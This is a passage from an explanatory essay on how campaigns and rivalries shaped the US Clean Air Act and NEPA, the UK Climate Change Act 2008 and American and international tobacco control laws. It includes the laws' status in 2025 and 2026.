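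In 1985, the legal scholars Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian proposed a different explanation, which they called the "politicians' dilemma". Nixon and Muskie might each have preferred a moderate law, but if one of them backed a moderate bill, the other could back a tougher one and take the credit. This competition led to a law more stringent than either man wanted.

The idea that rivalry between Nixon and Muskie produced a stronger law fits much of the evidence. Nixon's proposal pushed Muskie to support national standards, and Muskie's subcommittee responded to Nixon's 1980 goal by setting one for 1975. But rivalry explains Nixon's behavior better than Muskie's. White House memos show that Nixon signed a stronger law than he wanted, while Muskie fought for the 1975 date when he could easily have given it up. Some of the toughest ideas also came from other people. Eagleton supplied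 the deadlines and Sax the citizen suits, and Baker, a Republican, had no interest in helping Muskie beat a Republican president.

The theory also requires voters who will punish the politician with the weaker bill, and this is where the movement mattered most. Whitaker advised against opposing the Senate bill openly because the public would think Nixon "too soft on pollution". Just before the November 1970 elections, the House negotiators accepted the 1975 date. Billings wrote that after the elections nobody could quite remember having agreed to it, and the argument began again. This is fairly direct evidence that public pressure influenced the negotiators, though Muskie's stubbornness was still needed to secure the date.

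Neither the rivalry theory nor popular demand alone explains the National Environmental Policy Act. Its crucial clause was in the Senate's text nine months before Earth Day, and hardly anyone had noticed it, so no politician could gain by outbidding a rival over it. Public concern helped the bill through Congress, but the clause depended on Caldwell, who relied on money from the Conservation Foundation.

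Both laws still had to be enforced. Four months after signing the Clean Air Act, Nixon privately told car executives that his views were "extremely pro-business" and that he was fighting a delaying action. Five manufacturers asked for the extra year, and the EPA granted it in April 1973 after a court sent the case back to the agency. That June the agency's acting head wrote that meeting the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon limits was technologically feasible, as Muskie reported in the Congressional Record. By 1975 the final standards had been postponed to 1978, according to a later Congressional Record, and Rogers concedes that the country mostly missed the original air quality deadlines too. Eagleton's dates were too early, but they did get car makers to fit catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, to most new American cars of the 1975 model year.

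### Both laws in 2025 and 2026

Most of the core text of both statutes remains in force. The largest changes since January 2025 have come from presidential orders, agency rules and judges' interpretations of the existing text.

On his first day back in office, President Donald Trump told the Council on Environmental Quality to propose withdrawing its regulations on environmental impact statements, which had bound federal agencies since 1978. The council removed them in April 2025 and confirmed the decision in January 2026. Agencies must still write the statements, but each now follows its own procedures.

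In May 2025 the Supreme Court made environmental impact statements harder to challenge in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. An appeals court had faulted the railway's statement for neglecting the effects of extra drilling at one end of the line and extra refining at the other. All eight justices who took part disagreed. The majority told courts to give agencies substantial deference and called the National Environmental Policy Act "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". The strict duty to prepare a statement, established in *Calvert Cliffs*, still stands, but judges now have much less room to find fault with the statement's contents.

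In April 2025, Trump also exempted dozens of coal-fired power stations from tighter limits on mercury and other toxic metals, using a provision that Congress added to the Clean Air Act in 1990. It lets the president excuse a plant from limits on toxic pollutants for two years if the technology to meet them is unavailable and national security requires it. The 1970 committee had refused to make its standards depend on available technology.

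In February 2026 the EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and repealed every federal greenhouse gas limit on cars and lorries. The Clean Air Act says the EPA "shall" limit a pollutant from new vehicles once it judges that the pollutant contributes to such a danger. Billings and Jorling chose "shall" to leave officials no choice, but the duty begins only when the agency makes the finding. Public health and environmental groups sued within days to restore the finding.

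## How did Friends of the Earth's campaign become the UK Climate Change Act?

In Britain, Friends of the Earth drafted a bill first and then built a campaign, The Big Ask, around it. Thirty-five years earlier, the American environmental movement had left the drafting of the Clean Air Act to senators and their aides. The Big Ask grew out of a conversation in late 2004, and on 28 October 2008 the House of Commons voted for the Climate Change Act by 463 to 3.

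The fullest account is a study by Neil Carter, a political scientist at the University of York, and Mike Childs, who helped organise the campaign. Childs still worked for Friends of the Earth when they wrote it, which they disclose in a note. His position gave them internal reports and easy access to the campaign team, but also a reason to make the campaign look decisive. Outsiders agree with them on the main points, however. David Miliband, the environment secretary who announced the bill, said publicly that the group had played a big role. The BBC's political editor told viewers that ministers had dismissed the idea until the campaign grew and the opposition adopted it.

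### A budget in place of a target

In 2004 the Labour government aimed to cut carbon dioxide emissions to 20 per cent below their 1990 level by 2010. Emissions had fallen in the 1990s, largely because power companies switched from coal to gas, but had since levelled off. Bryony Worthington, a climate campaigner at Friends of the Earth, followed the annual figures and thought the official strategies were "pretty woeful". She discussed the problem with Martyn Williams, the group's parliamentary campaigner.

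Worthington objected to the form of the target as well as to the government's failure to meet it. A target for 2010 put no limit on emissions in 2009 or 2011. She preferred the approach of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which limited a country's total emissions over five years. She wanted nine or ten consecutive limits of this kind, up to 2050.

Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and promises to emit only 80 million in the fifth year from now. It could cut steadily, or it could do nothing until the last moment:

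| Million tonnes emitted | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady cuts | 96 | 92 | 88 | 84 | 80 | 440 |
| One late cut | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 480 |

Both paths meet the target, but the late cut puts 40 million more tonnes into the air. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a long time, so total emissions matter more than emissions in any one year. A five-year budget of 440 million tonnes would rule out the late cut, because a government that did nothing for four years would have only 40 million tonnes left for the fifth and would have to cut emissions by 60 per cent that year. Under the single-year target, emissions could also go back up to 100 million tonnes in year six, whereas under a budget system a new budget would begin that year.

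The idea also reversed the way officials made climate policy. They had been adding up the savings they expected from separate measures. Worthington, as lead author of Friends of the Earth's response to an official review, argued that the government should set the total first and then find policies to meet it. The revised programme of March 2006 kept the old method. In it, the government admitted that the country would miss the 2010 target, and the new measures would save only 2 to 3 million tonnes a year, according to Carter and Jacobs in *Explaining radical policy change*. Michael Jacobs, then an adviser to the chancellor, Gordon Brown, later called the review "a disastrous exercise in how not to do this effectively".

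### The two-page bill

Williams wrote the draft in early 2005. It would have required the government to cut carbon dioxide emissions by at least 3 per cent every year and report to Parliament annually. Ministers who failed repeatedly would have lost some of their pay. If each cut were 3 per cent of the previous year's emissions, the country would emit about 75 per cent less in 2050 than in 2005. The government's existing goal for 2050 was a cut of 60 per cent from the 1990 level.

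Williams set the draft out like a real bill, though the campaigners knew that only the government could get a law of this size through Parliament. They had learned this from earlier campaigns on home energy and road traffic, which relied on private members' bills, which individual MPs introduce. They had also learned from one of those campaigns to avoid a single target fifteen years away.

The draft did not say how the country should make the cuts. Friends of the Earth deliberately left this open, and did not even rule out nuclear power, to avoid a row that would distract from the bill. MPs who disagreed about reactors or fuel taxes could therefore all support it. The bill also imposed no immediate cost on voters, whereas Townsend's pension plan in the 1930s included a sales tax. The costs would come later, with the policies needed to meet the limits.

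When Friends of the Earth approached other environmental groups in February 2005, WWF and the bird charity RSPB at first waited to see how the idea fared, and Greenpeace rejected it but later changed its mind. Friends of the Earth went ahead alone and closed many of its other campaigns to pay for this one. On 7 April, a month before a general election, the former environment ministers Michael Meacher (Labour) and John Gummer (Conservative) introduced the draft in Parliament with Norman Baker, a Liberal Democrat.

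### Postcards to MPs

After the election the bill's supporters put down an early day motion, a kind of non-binding petition signed by MPs. They asked for a bill that would deliver annual cuts of 3 per cent, with regular reporting and "corrective processes", but left out ministers' pay (UK Parliament, 2005).

Friends of the Earth then lobbied MPs through their constituents. It found that about 200 postcards were usually enough to persuade an MP to sign, so its local groups tried to get that many sent to as many MPs as possible. By May 2006 about 100,000 people had sent one. Thom Yorke, Radiohead's singer, launched the campaign and played a concert for it, which helped recruit younger supporters. Friends of the Earth had originally hoped to sign up 15,000 people by the end of 2007 and to have a law by 2010.

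By the autumn of 2006, constituents had personally lobbied 620 of the 646 MPs. In the end, 412 MPs signed the motion, the fifth-highest total for any such motion since 1939. The Independent counted 202 Labour MPs among them, so the Labour government faced pressure from its own MPs.

The signatures alone did not produce a bill. Margaret Beckett, then environment secretary, rejected the idea when the campaign began, and Miliband, who replaced her in May 2006, was also not keen at first. The opposition helped to change his mind. David Cameron, who had become Conservative leader in December 2005, was using the environment to improve his party's image. Craig Bennett ran a business group that supported climate regulation at the time and later became chief executive of Friends of the Earth. He recalls in *CCA at 10* that Friends of the Earth decided to win over the Conservatives first, because Labour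 feared that they would call it anti-business.

On 1 September 2006 Cameron shared a platform with Tony Juniper, the director of Friends of the Earth, to call for a bill, and the Liberal Democrats declared their support the same day. Miliband said privately that Labour could not be seen as the only party against it. Within six weeks he announced that the government would legislate, and it included the bill in its official programme on 15 November.

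Carter and Jacobs call this a "competitive consensus", in which all the main parties tried to look greener than the others. Nixon and Muskie had a similar rivalry, but here the parties were competing over a proposal that campaigners had written. Carter and Jacobs also treat The Big Ask as one of several causes. The science was becoming more alarming, and in October 2006 a government-commissioned report by the economist Nicholas Stern warned that climate change could badly damage economic growth. In Kingdon's terms, Friends of the Earth was the policy entrepreneur that had a solution ready when politicians began looking for one.

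### What changed on the way to the Act

Cameron published his own model bill in October 2006, which kept the annual targets and added an independent committee. A Conservative motion proposed that the committee set the yearly targets itself (UK Parliament, 2006). The government accepted a committee but made it advisory, and ministers kept the power to set the limits.

The government refused annual targets. Miliband called them "silly", because one cold winter could push up fuel use and put ministers in breach of the law. Friends of the Earth replied that the annual report could allow for the weather. It also worried that if a multi-year period spanned an election, the new government could blame its predecessor for a missed limit. Bennett says the group also pushed for three-year budgets. The government settled on five-year budgets, with a non-binding range for each year.

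By then Miliband had brought Worthington into government from the campaign to help draft the bill. In BusinessGreen's *Ten years on* she called the work "probably the most productive six months of my life". While there, she came to see the campaign's insistence on annual targets as a distraction from the original aim of a steady downward path. The government's main change to the campaign's bill, the five-year budget, was closer to her first idea than the campaign's own slogan was. She said in Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does and does not mean* that she and Williams had started from five-yearly budgets.

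The long-term target moved towards what campaigners wanted. The government's draft of March 2007 aimed for a 60 per cent cut in emissions by 2050, while Friends of the Earth and other groups demanded 80. That September Gordon Brown, who had since become prime minister, asked the new Climate Change Committee whether 60 was enough. More than 80 Labour MPs called for the higher figure in June 2008. The committee recommended 80 per cent before the law that created it had passed, and Ed Miliband, the first energy and climate secretary, accepted the figure in October.

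Carter and Childs also count the inclusion of aviation and shipping as a win for the campaign, but it was a partial one. Bennett remembers that the campaigners were very worried that the Act left these emissions out. Ministers did not ask the Commons until June 2026 to approve regulations that formally include them in the budgets, starting with the one for 2033 to 2037, according to the minister's speech in Westminster Brief's *Climate change* (2026).

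### How the finished law works

Section 4 of the *Climate Change Act 2008* requires the Secretary of State to set a carbon budget for every five-year period from 2008 and ensure the country stays within it. Ministers must set each budget about twelve years ahead. The Committee on Climate Change, which Dudley (2024) describes as the oldest advisory body of its kind in the world, recommends a figure. Ministers may choose a different one but must explain why, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the budget. Ministers must then draw up policies they believe will meet it, and the committee reports to Parliament on progress every year.

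The penalty on ministers' pay was dropped, and campaigners have used the courts instead. Friends of the Earth and others sued over the government's plans for meeting later carbon budgets and won, including in *Friends of the Earth v Secretary of State for Energy Security*, which Mr Justice Sheldon decided in May 2024. The rulings required the government to write a new plan. As with American environmental impact statements, campaigners could make officials redo inadequate work, but ministers still chose the policies.

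The first budget allowed emissions equivalent to 3,018 million tonnes of carbon dioxide over 2008 to 2012, and the UK emitted 36 million tonnes less, according to the government's *Carbon budgets*. It also met the next two budgets. By early 2025 it was on track for the fourth, which runs to 2027. But Friends of the Earth's *The Climate Change Committee's forthcoming 7th Carbon Budget Advice* reported the committee's warning that credible policies covered less than a quarter of what the sixth required. Setting the limit twelve years ahead gives businesses time to plan, but it also lets ministers promise cuts that their successors will have to make.

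### Why the campaign stalled elsewhere in Europe

Friends of the Earth launched a European version of the campaign in Brussels in February 2008, and its sister groups in seven countries began lobbying for laws of their own. The British Foreign Office, by then under David Miliband, worked with the group on seminars in nine European capitals in 2009 and 2010, where officials, business people and campaigners explained the Act.

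The financial crisis had pushed climate change down governments' lists of concerns, and the sister groups were smaller and poorer than the British one. The method was also harder to use abroad. Two hundred postcards can worry an MP who depends on the votes of one constituency, but in many European countries people vote for a party's list of candidates, so there is often no single local member to press.

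Hungary came closest during those years. More than 400 civil society groups and parliament's environment committee supported a draft climate law, but the fossil fuel industry opposed it and the Socialist government withdrew it just before the April 2010 election. The right-wing party Fidesz won, and the proposal went no further.

Austria, Denmark, Finland, Ireland and Sweden passed climate laws of varying strength between 2011 and 2017. Carter and Childs did not examine whether the local campaigns contributed to these laws. The governments may instead have copied the British text, which was not the route Friends of the Earth had planned.

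In the UK, Friends of the Earth also struggled to follow up its success. Some of its campaigners wanted to help put the Act into effect in particular industries and cities. Colleagues whose work had been short of money wanted the organisation to return to campaigning on nature, and it moved on to rainforests and the food chain.

### The Act in 2025 and 2026

In 2019 Parliament tightened the 2050 target to net zero, which requires the UK to remove as much greenhouse gas as it still emits. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, announced that her party would repeal the whole Act if it won a majority (Ward, 2025, *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*). She called it "Labour's law", although her party had demanded a climate bill before the Labour government agreed to one. Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, had already promised to scrap the net zero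 target.

*The political sustainability of climate policy revisited* (University of Sussex, 2025) returns to doubts its author had in 2013 about the Act's political future. It argues that agreement between the parties had protected the Act, whereas many people thought the Act had maintained the agreement. Although the 2008 vote was nearly unanimous, a third of Conservative MPs in a survey that July were not convinced that humans were changing the climate. The paper also argues that the Act had done too little to create supporters who would defend it. New green jobs are often less unionised than the old ones, and households do not yet get the full benefit of cheap wind and solar power because gas still sets the price of electricity much of the time.

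The campaign did not specify how emissions should be cut. This made the bill easy for MPs to sign, but his argument suggests that they had agreed to a target without agreeing to any way of meeting it.

The seventh carbon budget tested the Act in June 2026. Ed Miliband (2026), again energy secretary, proposed an emissions limit of 535 million tonnes for 2038 to 2042, about 87 per cent below the 1990 level. That allows roughly 107 million tonnes a year, compared with about 600 million under the first budget. The House of Lords voted 61 to 60 for an amendment regretting the order's effect on energy prices and industry, according to UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026).

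The Commons approved the budget the next day by 329 to 93. TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) lists 85 Conservative and 6 Reform MPs against, and none from either party in favour. In 2021, the sixth budget had gone through a committee without a full Commons debate, according to ECIU's *Analysis*.

Labour's own commitment has since come into question. In October, John Healey, the chancellor in Andy Burnham's new government, announced a "new course on energy" focused on keeping bills low, according to Carbon Brief's *UK budget 2026* (2026). *Budget 2026* (2026), by the campaign group VoteClimate, called the budget a sign of indifference to the climate crisis. The Act remains in force, but a future government with a majority could repeal it with an ordinary Act of Parliament.

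## How did the campaign against smoking get from health warnings to smoke-free laws and a treaty?

Friends of the Earth wrote its climate bill first and then recruited people to demand it. In the American campaign against smoking, government scientists made the case years before ordinary people organised, and the first law that followed protected tobacco companies more than it restrained them.

On 11 January 1964 a committee advising the Surgeon General, who heads the US Public Health Service, concluded that "cigarette smoking is causally related to lung cancer in men". As the sociologist Constance Nathanson explains in *Social Movements as Catalysts for Policy Change* (1999), the committee reviewed existing studies rather than doing new experiments. It put the federal government's authority behind the result and called for "appropriate remedial action", but left others to decide what that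 should be.

### The 1965 warning

Within a week the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that polices misleading advertising, proposed requiring warnings on cigarette packs and in advertisements. One proposed warning was that cigarettes might cause death from cancer. Several state legislatures were also working on labelling laws, so the companies faced a blunt federal warning and perhaps a different label in every state.

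The tobacco companies had allies in Washington. Southern Democrats from tobacco-growing states had the seniority to chair congressional committees, and President Lyndon Johnson telephoned the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission to berate him for persecuting the industry. In July 1965 Congress took the decision on warnings away from the commission by passing the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act. The act required every pack to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", with no mention of cancer or death, and barred the commission from requiring warnings in advertisements until 1969.

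The Act also stopped states from requiring any other health statement on the pack. This is preemption, in which a higher government takes away a lower government's power to make its own rules on a subject. New York, for example, could no longer require the word "cancer" on packs sold there. The companies had to print one mild federal warning, but without the Act they could have faced harsher ones from as many as fifty states.

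The clause later helped the cigarette companies in court too. In 1992, in a case over the death of Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey smoker, the Supreme Court ruled that the 1965 wording did not stop people from suing under state law. But Congress had broadened the clause in a second Act, which took effect in 1970, and the court held that this version blocked claims that the companies' later advertising should have carried stronger warnings. The court still allowed claims of fraud and conspiracy.

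Health campaigners at the time saw the 1965 Act as a victory for the tobacco industry. Nathanson thinks they overlooked a clause that required a yearly official report on smoking and health. Like Lynton Caldwell's clause in the National Environmental Policy Act, it drew little notice but required officials to do something specific. The reports gave campaigners fresh evidence and newspaper coverage throughout the 1970s and 1980s.

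Congress did little else to limit smoking. Its second Act on cigarettes banned advertising them on radio and television and strengthened the warning on packs to say that smoking was hazardous, rather than that it might be. Between 1966 and 1976, Congress also exempted tobacco from five laws on packaging, drugs, consumer products and dangerous chemicals.

Nobody was pressing it very hard. The American Medical Association refused to endorse the 1964 report. The American Cancer Society had paid for some of the most important research, but it held that the decision to smoke belonged to the individual. One of its officials later recalled branches in the tobacco states warning that a fight with the industry would ruin their fundraising.

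### Other people's smoke

In early 1971 Clara Gouin, a Maryland environmental campaigner whose father had died of lung cancer, founded the Group Against Smokers' Pollution, or GASP, with some friends in her living room. The local lung association lent her space, a duplicating machine and its mailing list. Her budget never passed $10,000 a year, but by 1974 GASP had 56 chapters in the United States.

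GASP shifted the focus from the harm smokers did to themselves to the harm they did to others. Smokers had arguably chosen the risk, but their coworkers had not, and even Americans who disliked government interference mostly accepted that the state could stop one person from harming another. The shift also gave campaigners a rule that a city could pass. Regulating the contents of cigarettes meant beating the industry in Congress, while restricting smoking in restaurants needed only a majority on the city council.

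The earliest laws mostly separated smokers from nonsmokers. In 1973 federal regulators required no-smoking sections on airliners, and Arizona became the first state to ban smoking in some public places because of the danger to others. Minnesota's Clean Indoor Air Act of 1975 went further and restricted smoking in most public places to designated areas, but smoke still drifted into the nonsmoking areas.

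Scientific evidence on second-hand smoke was limited at first. The Surgeon General's report mentioned the possible danger in 1972 and gave it a section in 1975. The 1986 report was devoted to the subject and concluded that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer in healthy non-smokers, and that separating smokers from non-smokers in the same air space reduces exposure but does not eliminate it. The Environmental Protection Agency classed second-hand smoke as a known human carcinogen in 1993.

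Nathanson argues that the movement did not need this evidence to start. People demand much less proof of a risk when others impose it on them, and by 1971 they already knew that smoking killed smokers. Between 1974 and 1987 the share of Americans who thought smoking hazardous to non-smokers rose from 46 to 81 per cent, and much of the rise probably came before the strongest studies. The science seems to have mattered more for the content of the rules. Annoyance was enough to justify a no-smoking section, but after the 1986 report it was hard to argue that a section protected a waiter who worked in both halves of the room.

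### Taking a model ordinance apart

GASP's California chapters narrowly lost statewide ballot measures to restrict smoking in 1978 and 1980. But they had succeeded in Berkeley and Los Altos, and concluded that tobacco companies' money had less influence in a city than in a state, so they turned to local councils. In 1986 they took the name Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights. By 1993 more than 500 communities had some kind of smoking rule.

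Few town councils have a lawyer who specialises in tobacco, so the group wrote an ordinance for them, with a blank for the city's name. The National Cancer Institute's *Model Tobacco Control Ordinances* (2020) includes the May 1999 version and reports that hundreds of communities had used the group's wording.

The key term is "enclosed area", whose definition begins "all space between a floor and ceiling which is enclosed on all sides". The sides must be solid walls or windows that reach the ceiling, and doorways do not count as gaps. A patio with one open side therefore falls outside the ban. Space behind a low partition, such as an office cubicle, counts as part of the larger room.

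Other clauses answer objections that a café owner or an employer might raise:

- "Smoking" includes carrying a lit cigarette, so an inspector need not catch anyone inhaling.
- Employers must provide a smoke-free workplace but need not pay for building work.
- The ban covers bars and restaurants alike, which avoids arguments over which is which.
- Private homes are exempt unless they double as a day-care or health facility. Tobacco shops and a quarter of hotel rooms are also exempt.

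Enforcement costs the city very little. When health or fire inspectors visit for some other reason, the owner must certify that the business complies. Any citizen can complain to the health department or go to court, and employers may not punish staff who object to smoke. Fines are at most $100 for a first violation, $200 for a second within a year and $500 for each one after that.

The 1999 text let people smoke only at a "reasonable distance" from the building but gave no figure. Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights (2019) later recommended a minimum of 15 to 20 feet. The group had earlier warned against exempting bars without making clear whether the exemption covers a bar inside a restaurant, because such contradictions make an ordinance harder to enforce and easier to challenge in court (Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, 2018). It has also replaced criminal penalties with civil ones and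 now encourages cities to let offenders correct a violation before they pay a penalty, according to *ANR's Smokefree Model Ordinance Has Been Updated*.

### The industry goes to the state capitals

As early as 1978, a poll commissioned by the industry's Tobacco Institute described the non-smokers' rights movement as the greatest single threat to the business. *The Policy Dystopia Model*, a study of tobacco companies' political work worldwide, found that they try first to defeat a rule, then to delay or weaken it, and also to make future rules harder to pass.

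Tobacco companies lobbied for state laws that preempted local smoking rules, because they could send lobbyists to fifty state capitals but not to every town council. A typical bill might require restaurants to set aside a few no-smoking tables and forbid cities to require more. Legislators could vote for such a bill and tell constituents they had passed a clean air law. Some of these laws also cancelled ordinances that towns had already passed.

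Between 1982 and 1996, 31 states passed laws preempting local rules on indoor smoking, sales to minors or tobacco marketing. The tobacco industry began pushing for such laws in 1985, and their number rose sharply in the 1990s, according to *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (2025).

Campaigners then spent years undoing state laws that preempted, or barred, stricter local smoking rules. In 2002 Delaware became the first state to repeal its ban, and eight others followed over the next decade or so, although North Carolina did so only for some settings. The number of states that preempted local rules for workplaces or restaurants fell from 19 at the end of 2004 to 12 at the end of 2009, according to NAQC's *State Preemption of Local Smoke-Free Laws in Government/Private Work Sites and Restaurants* (2010), which summarises a federal count. The number with any form of tobacco preemption,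 including preemption of local rules on sales, fell more slowly and was still 23 in March 2018 (*A Qualitative Study to Explore Perception of Impacts of Preemption*).

More localities passed smoke-free workplace laws after Illinois and Louisiana repealed preemption, which suggests that these clauses had held local laws back. *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* followed the 18 states that preempted local workplace rules at some point between 1999 and 2021. In Illinois, 2 localities passed smoke-free workplace laws during preemption and 27 did so after repeal. In Louisiana, none did before repeal and 21 did afterwards. Florida, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Tennessee preempted local workplace rules throughout, and no locality in them passed a smoke-free law of any kind. Support for smoking restrictions had probably grown in the states that repealed preemption, so repeal may not explain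 the whole difference.

A strong state law can also preempt local rules. When California made most workplaces smoke-free in 1994, it preempted local workplace rules, and its cities then closed many of the gaps the state had left, such as outdoor areas. Campaigners therefore have to weigh the protection a state law gives against the local action it forbids. Supporters and opponents of a federal AI law now have to make the same comparison.

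In 2000, no state had a comprehensive smoke-free law, meaning one that covers workplaces, restaurants and bars. By 2015, 27 did, and nearly half of Americans lived under a state or local one (CDC, *State and Local Comprehensive Smoke-Free Laws for Worksites, Restaurants, and Bars*). But the industry's tactic of preemption, in which state law bars stricter local rules, continued after the argument over second-hand smoke ended. Of the 40 states that raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21, seven added or widened preemption in the process and none removed it (*Preemption in State Tobacco Minimum Legal Sales Age Laws in the US*).

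### Why smoking and not guns?

Nathanson compared the antismoking movement with the American gun control movement to find out why it had been much more successful by the mid-1990s. Cigarettes and guns were both common and glamorous. Both campaigns began in the late 1960s and early 1970s, drew mainly on the white middle class and faced rich, well-connected opponents. But local smoking rules had multiplied, while few cities had restricted guns and 22 states had made it easier to carry a concealed gun.

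She gives most weight to how each side described the danger. Doctors and scientists largely agreed about smoking, whereas scholars disagreed about whether guns caused violence or were merely used in it. In a 1993 Gallup poll, 42 per cent of Americans thought a gun made a home safer, while cigarettes were not seen as protecting anyone. Non-smokers could also claim a right to clean air, but in the gun debate the National Rifle Association (NRA) had already claimed the language of rights, citing the Second Amendment.

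The two campaigns and their opponents were also organised differently. Gouin had the lung association behind her, but most local gun control groups were, in one activist's words, "dedicated people with a hunk of letterhead". The NRA had a large and loyal membership that could press politicians in every district. Smokers' rights groups were never much more than fronts for the tobacco companies, even though tens of millions of Americans smoked.

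Public support alone does not explain the result. The Brady bill, which required background checks on handgun buyers, took more than five years to pass even though between 88 and 95 per cent of Americans backed it.

The smoking and gun control movements differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. Nathanson also left out tobacco taxes and advertising, and admits that including some of the measures she omitted might have made the smoking movement look worse. Her result holds best for cities and states. In Congress, the tobacco companies won about as often as the NRA did, and gun control campaigners got two federal laws passed, one in 1993 and one in 1994.

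Preemption probably deserves more weight than Nathanson gives it. Morton Grove, Illinois, banned handguns in 1981, and the gun lobby responded by persuading most state legislatures to forbid local gun laws. More than forty states now do. Tobacco companies also pushed for state laws that would block local ones, but by then cities had been passing smoking ordinances for years, and other cities could point to places where restaurants had survived. Nathanson's explanation still helps, because cities acted early only where residents had organised.

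### The 1998 bill, the settlement and the 2009 law

Internal documents that surfaced in 1994 showed that tobacco companies had known since the early 1950s that cigarettes caused disease and addiction. State attorneys general sued the companies for the cost of treating sick smokers. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued rules that treated nicotine as a drug, but the Supreme Court decided in 2000 that Congress had never given it the power to regulate tobacco.

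In June 1997 the companies and the attorneys general announced a national deal. The companies would pay hundreds of billions of dollars and accept FDA regulation in return for protection from many lawsuits. Only Congress could grant that protection. Nathanson notes that the proposal split the movement between those who thought it was the best deal available and those who thought it was a sell-out.

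The bill that John McCain of Arizona brought to the Senate floor would have raised the price of a pack by $1.10 and given the companies much less protection than they had negotiated. They spent heavily on advertisements that called it a tax rise. In June 1998 its supporters fell three votes short of the 60 they needed to end debate, and the bill died.

The attorneys general then made a deal that did not need Congress. Under the Master Settlement Agreement of November 1998, the companies promised to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. They also gave up billboards, cartoon characters and branded merchandise. Because they had accepted these limits by contract, they could not easily challenge them in court on free speech grounds. But the settlement gave the FDA no authority over cigarettes, and it left states free to spend the money on roads or tax cuts. Nathanson writes that the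 movement took no direct part in the settlement.

The federal government brought its own case against the tobacco companies in 1999. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that they had broken racketeering law by conspiring to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking.

Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009, eleven years after the McCain bill failed. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act passed the Senate 79 to 17, and President Barack Obama signed it on 22 June. The majority was large partly because Philip Morris, the biggest cigarette maker, supported the bill. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the main group lobbying for it, had helped work out terms the company could accept.

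Philip Morris's rivals called the Act the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising would help whichever brand was already the best known. Some public health researchers and campaigners also distrusted a law that the company wanted. They feared that smokers would take FDA oversight as a sign that cigarettes had become safer. They also objected that the Act forbade the agency to ban cigarettes or cut nicotine to zero, and that it banned sweet and fruit flavours but left menthol, the only flavour that sold widely. Supporters answered that no bill would pass if the whole industry opposed it, and that the agency could still order nicotine cut to a level that might not be addictive.

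The text partly supports both sides. It preserved the power of states and cities to restrict smoking and tobacco sales, and loosened the 1965 clause to let them limit when and where companies advertised. But it allowed, and did not require, the FDA to act against menthol. The agency proposed a ban in 2022, and the Trump administration withdrew it in January 2025.

### A treaty to fill in later

Since 1970, the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, had been asking governments to reduce smoking. Its experts set out suitable policies in 1979, as Puska and Daube recount in *Impact assessment of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2018), but governments did not have to follow the requests or the policies.

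In the mid-1990s, two American legal scholars, Ruth Roemer and Allyn Taylor, proposed making the advice binding through a framework convention, a treaty that sets out general duties and leaves the details for its members to add. WHO's constitution let it negotiate treaties, but it had never done so. Governments had already used framework conventions to protect the ozone layer and the climate. The form suited tobacco because states could join before they had agreed on every detail.

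WHO's governing assembly backed the idea of a tobacco treaty in 1996. Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway, became head of WHO in 1998 and made the treaty a priority. During the negotiations, an alliance of campaign groups gave a "Dirty Ashtray" award to delegations it thought obstructive. The assembly adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control unanimously on 21 May 2003, and 168 countries and other bodies had signed it by the time signatures closed (*Fighting Tobacco Smoking*). It took effect in 2005 and bound 181 parties by 2019 (da Costa e Silva 2019, *Foreword by the Secretariat of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*).

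Some duties in the treaty are precise, such as the rule that health warnings must cover at least 30 per cent of the main faces of a pack, and should cover half. Other duties are more general. Article 8 requires countries to protect people from tobacco smoke in indoor workplaces and public places, but does not specify whether a well-ventilated smoking room is enough.

In 2007 the Conference of the Parties, where all the members meet, adopted guidelines that recommend completely smoke-free indoor spaces within five years of a country joining the treaty. The guidelines give two reasons, that no level of exposure is safe and that ventilation does not work. Later guidelines encourage countries to consider plain packaging and to limit officials' contact with the industry. Because guidelines do not amend the treaty, no parliament has to ratify them, so the members can update the rules fairly quickly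 as the science changes. But a government can disregard a guideline more easily than an article of the treaty. To fight smuggling, which requires countries to share records and help one another's police, the members negotiated a separate binding protocol.

The treaty has no inspectors or fines. Governments report on their own progress, and the results vary. *Influence of the WHO framework convention on tobacco control on tobacco legislation* examined six African countries. All but Malawi had joined the treaty, and their laws differed with the strength of the industry and the priorities of their leaders. The United States signed the treaty in 2004 but has never ratified it. Cohen, Myers and Ahluwalia (2023), in *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control Learnings*, agreed with two critics that a pandemic treaty should draw on experience with the convention, but said the critics had mischaracterised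 it. Matthew Myers was not neutral, since he had led the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

Campaigners have also turned the treaty into model text for city councils. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2025) offers cities around the world a template ordinance based on the convention, its guidelines and later decisions by its parties, with notes showing drafters where to insert local details.

### Bans by year of birth

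The newest tobacco laws restrict sales by date of birth instead of setting a minimum age. Brookline, a town in Massachusetts, voted in 2020 to stop shops selling tobacco to anyone born in 2000 or later. Shopkeepers argued that the state's age limit of 21 preempted the town's rule, but the state's highest court rejected that argument in 2024. Other Massachusetts towns have adopted similar rules. New Zealand passed a national version in 2022, but a new government repealed it in 2024, before the sales ban took effect.

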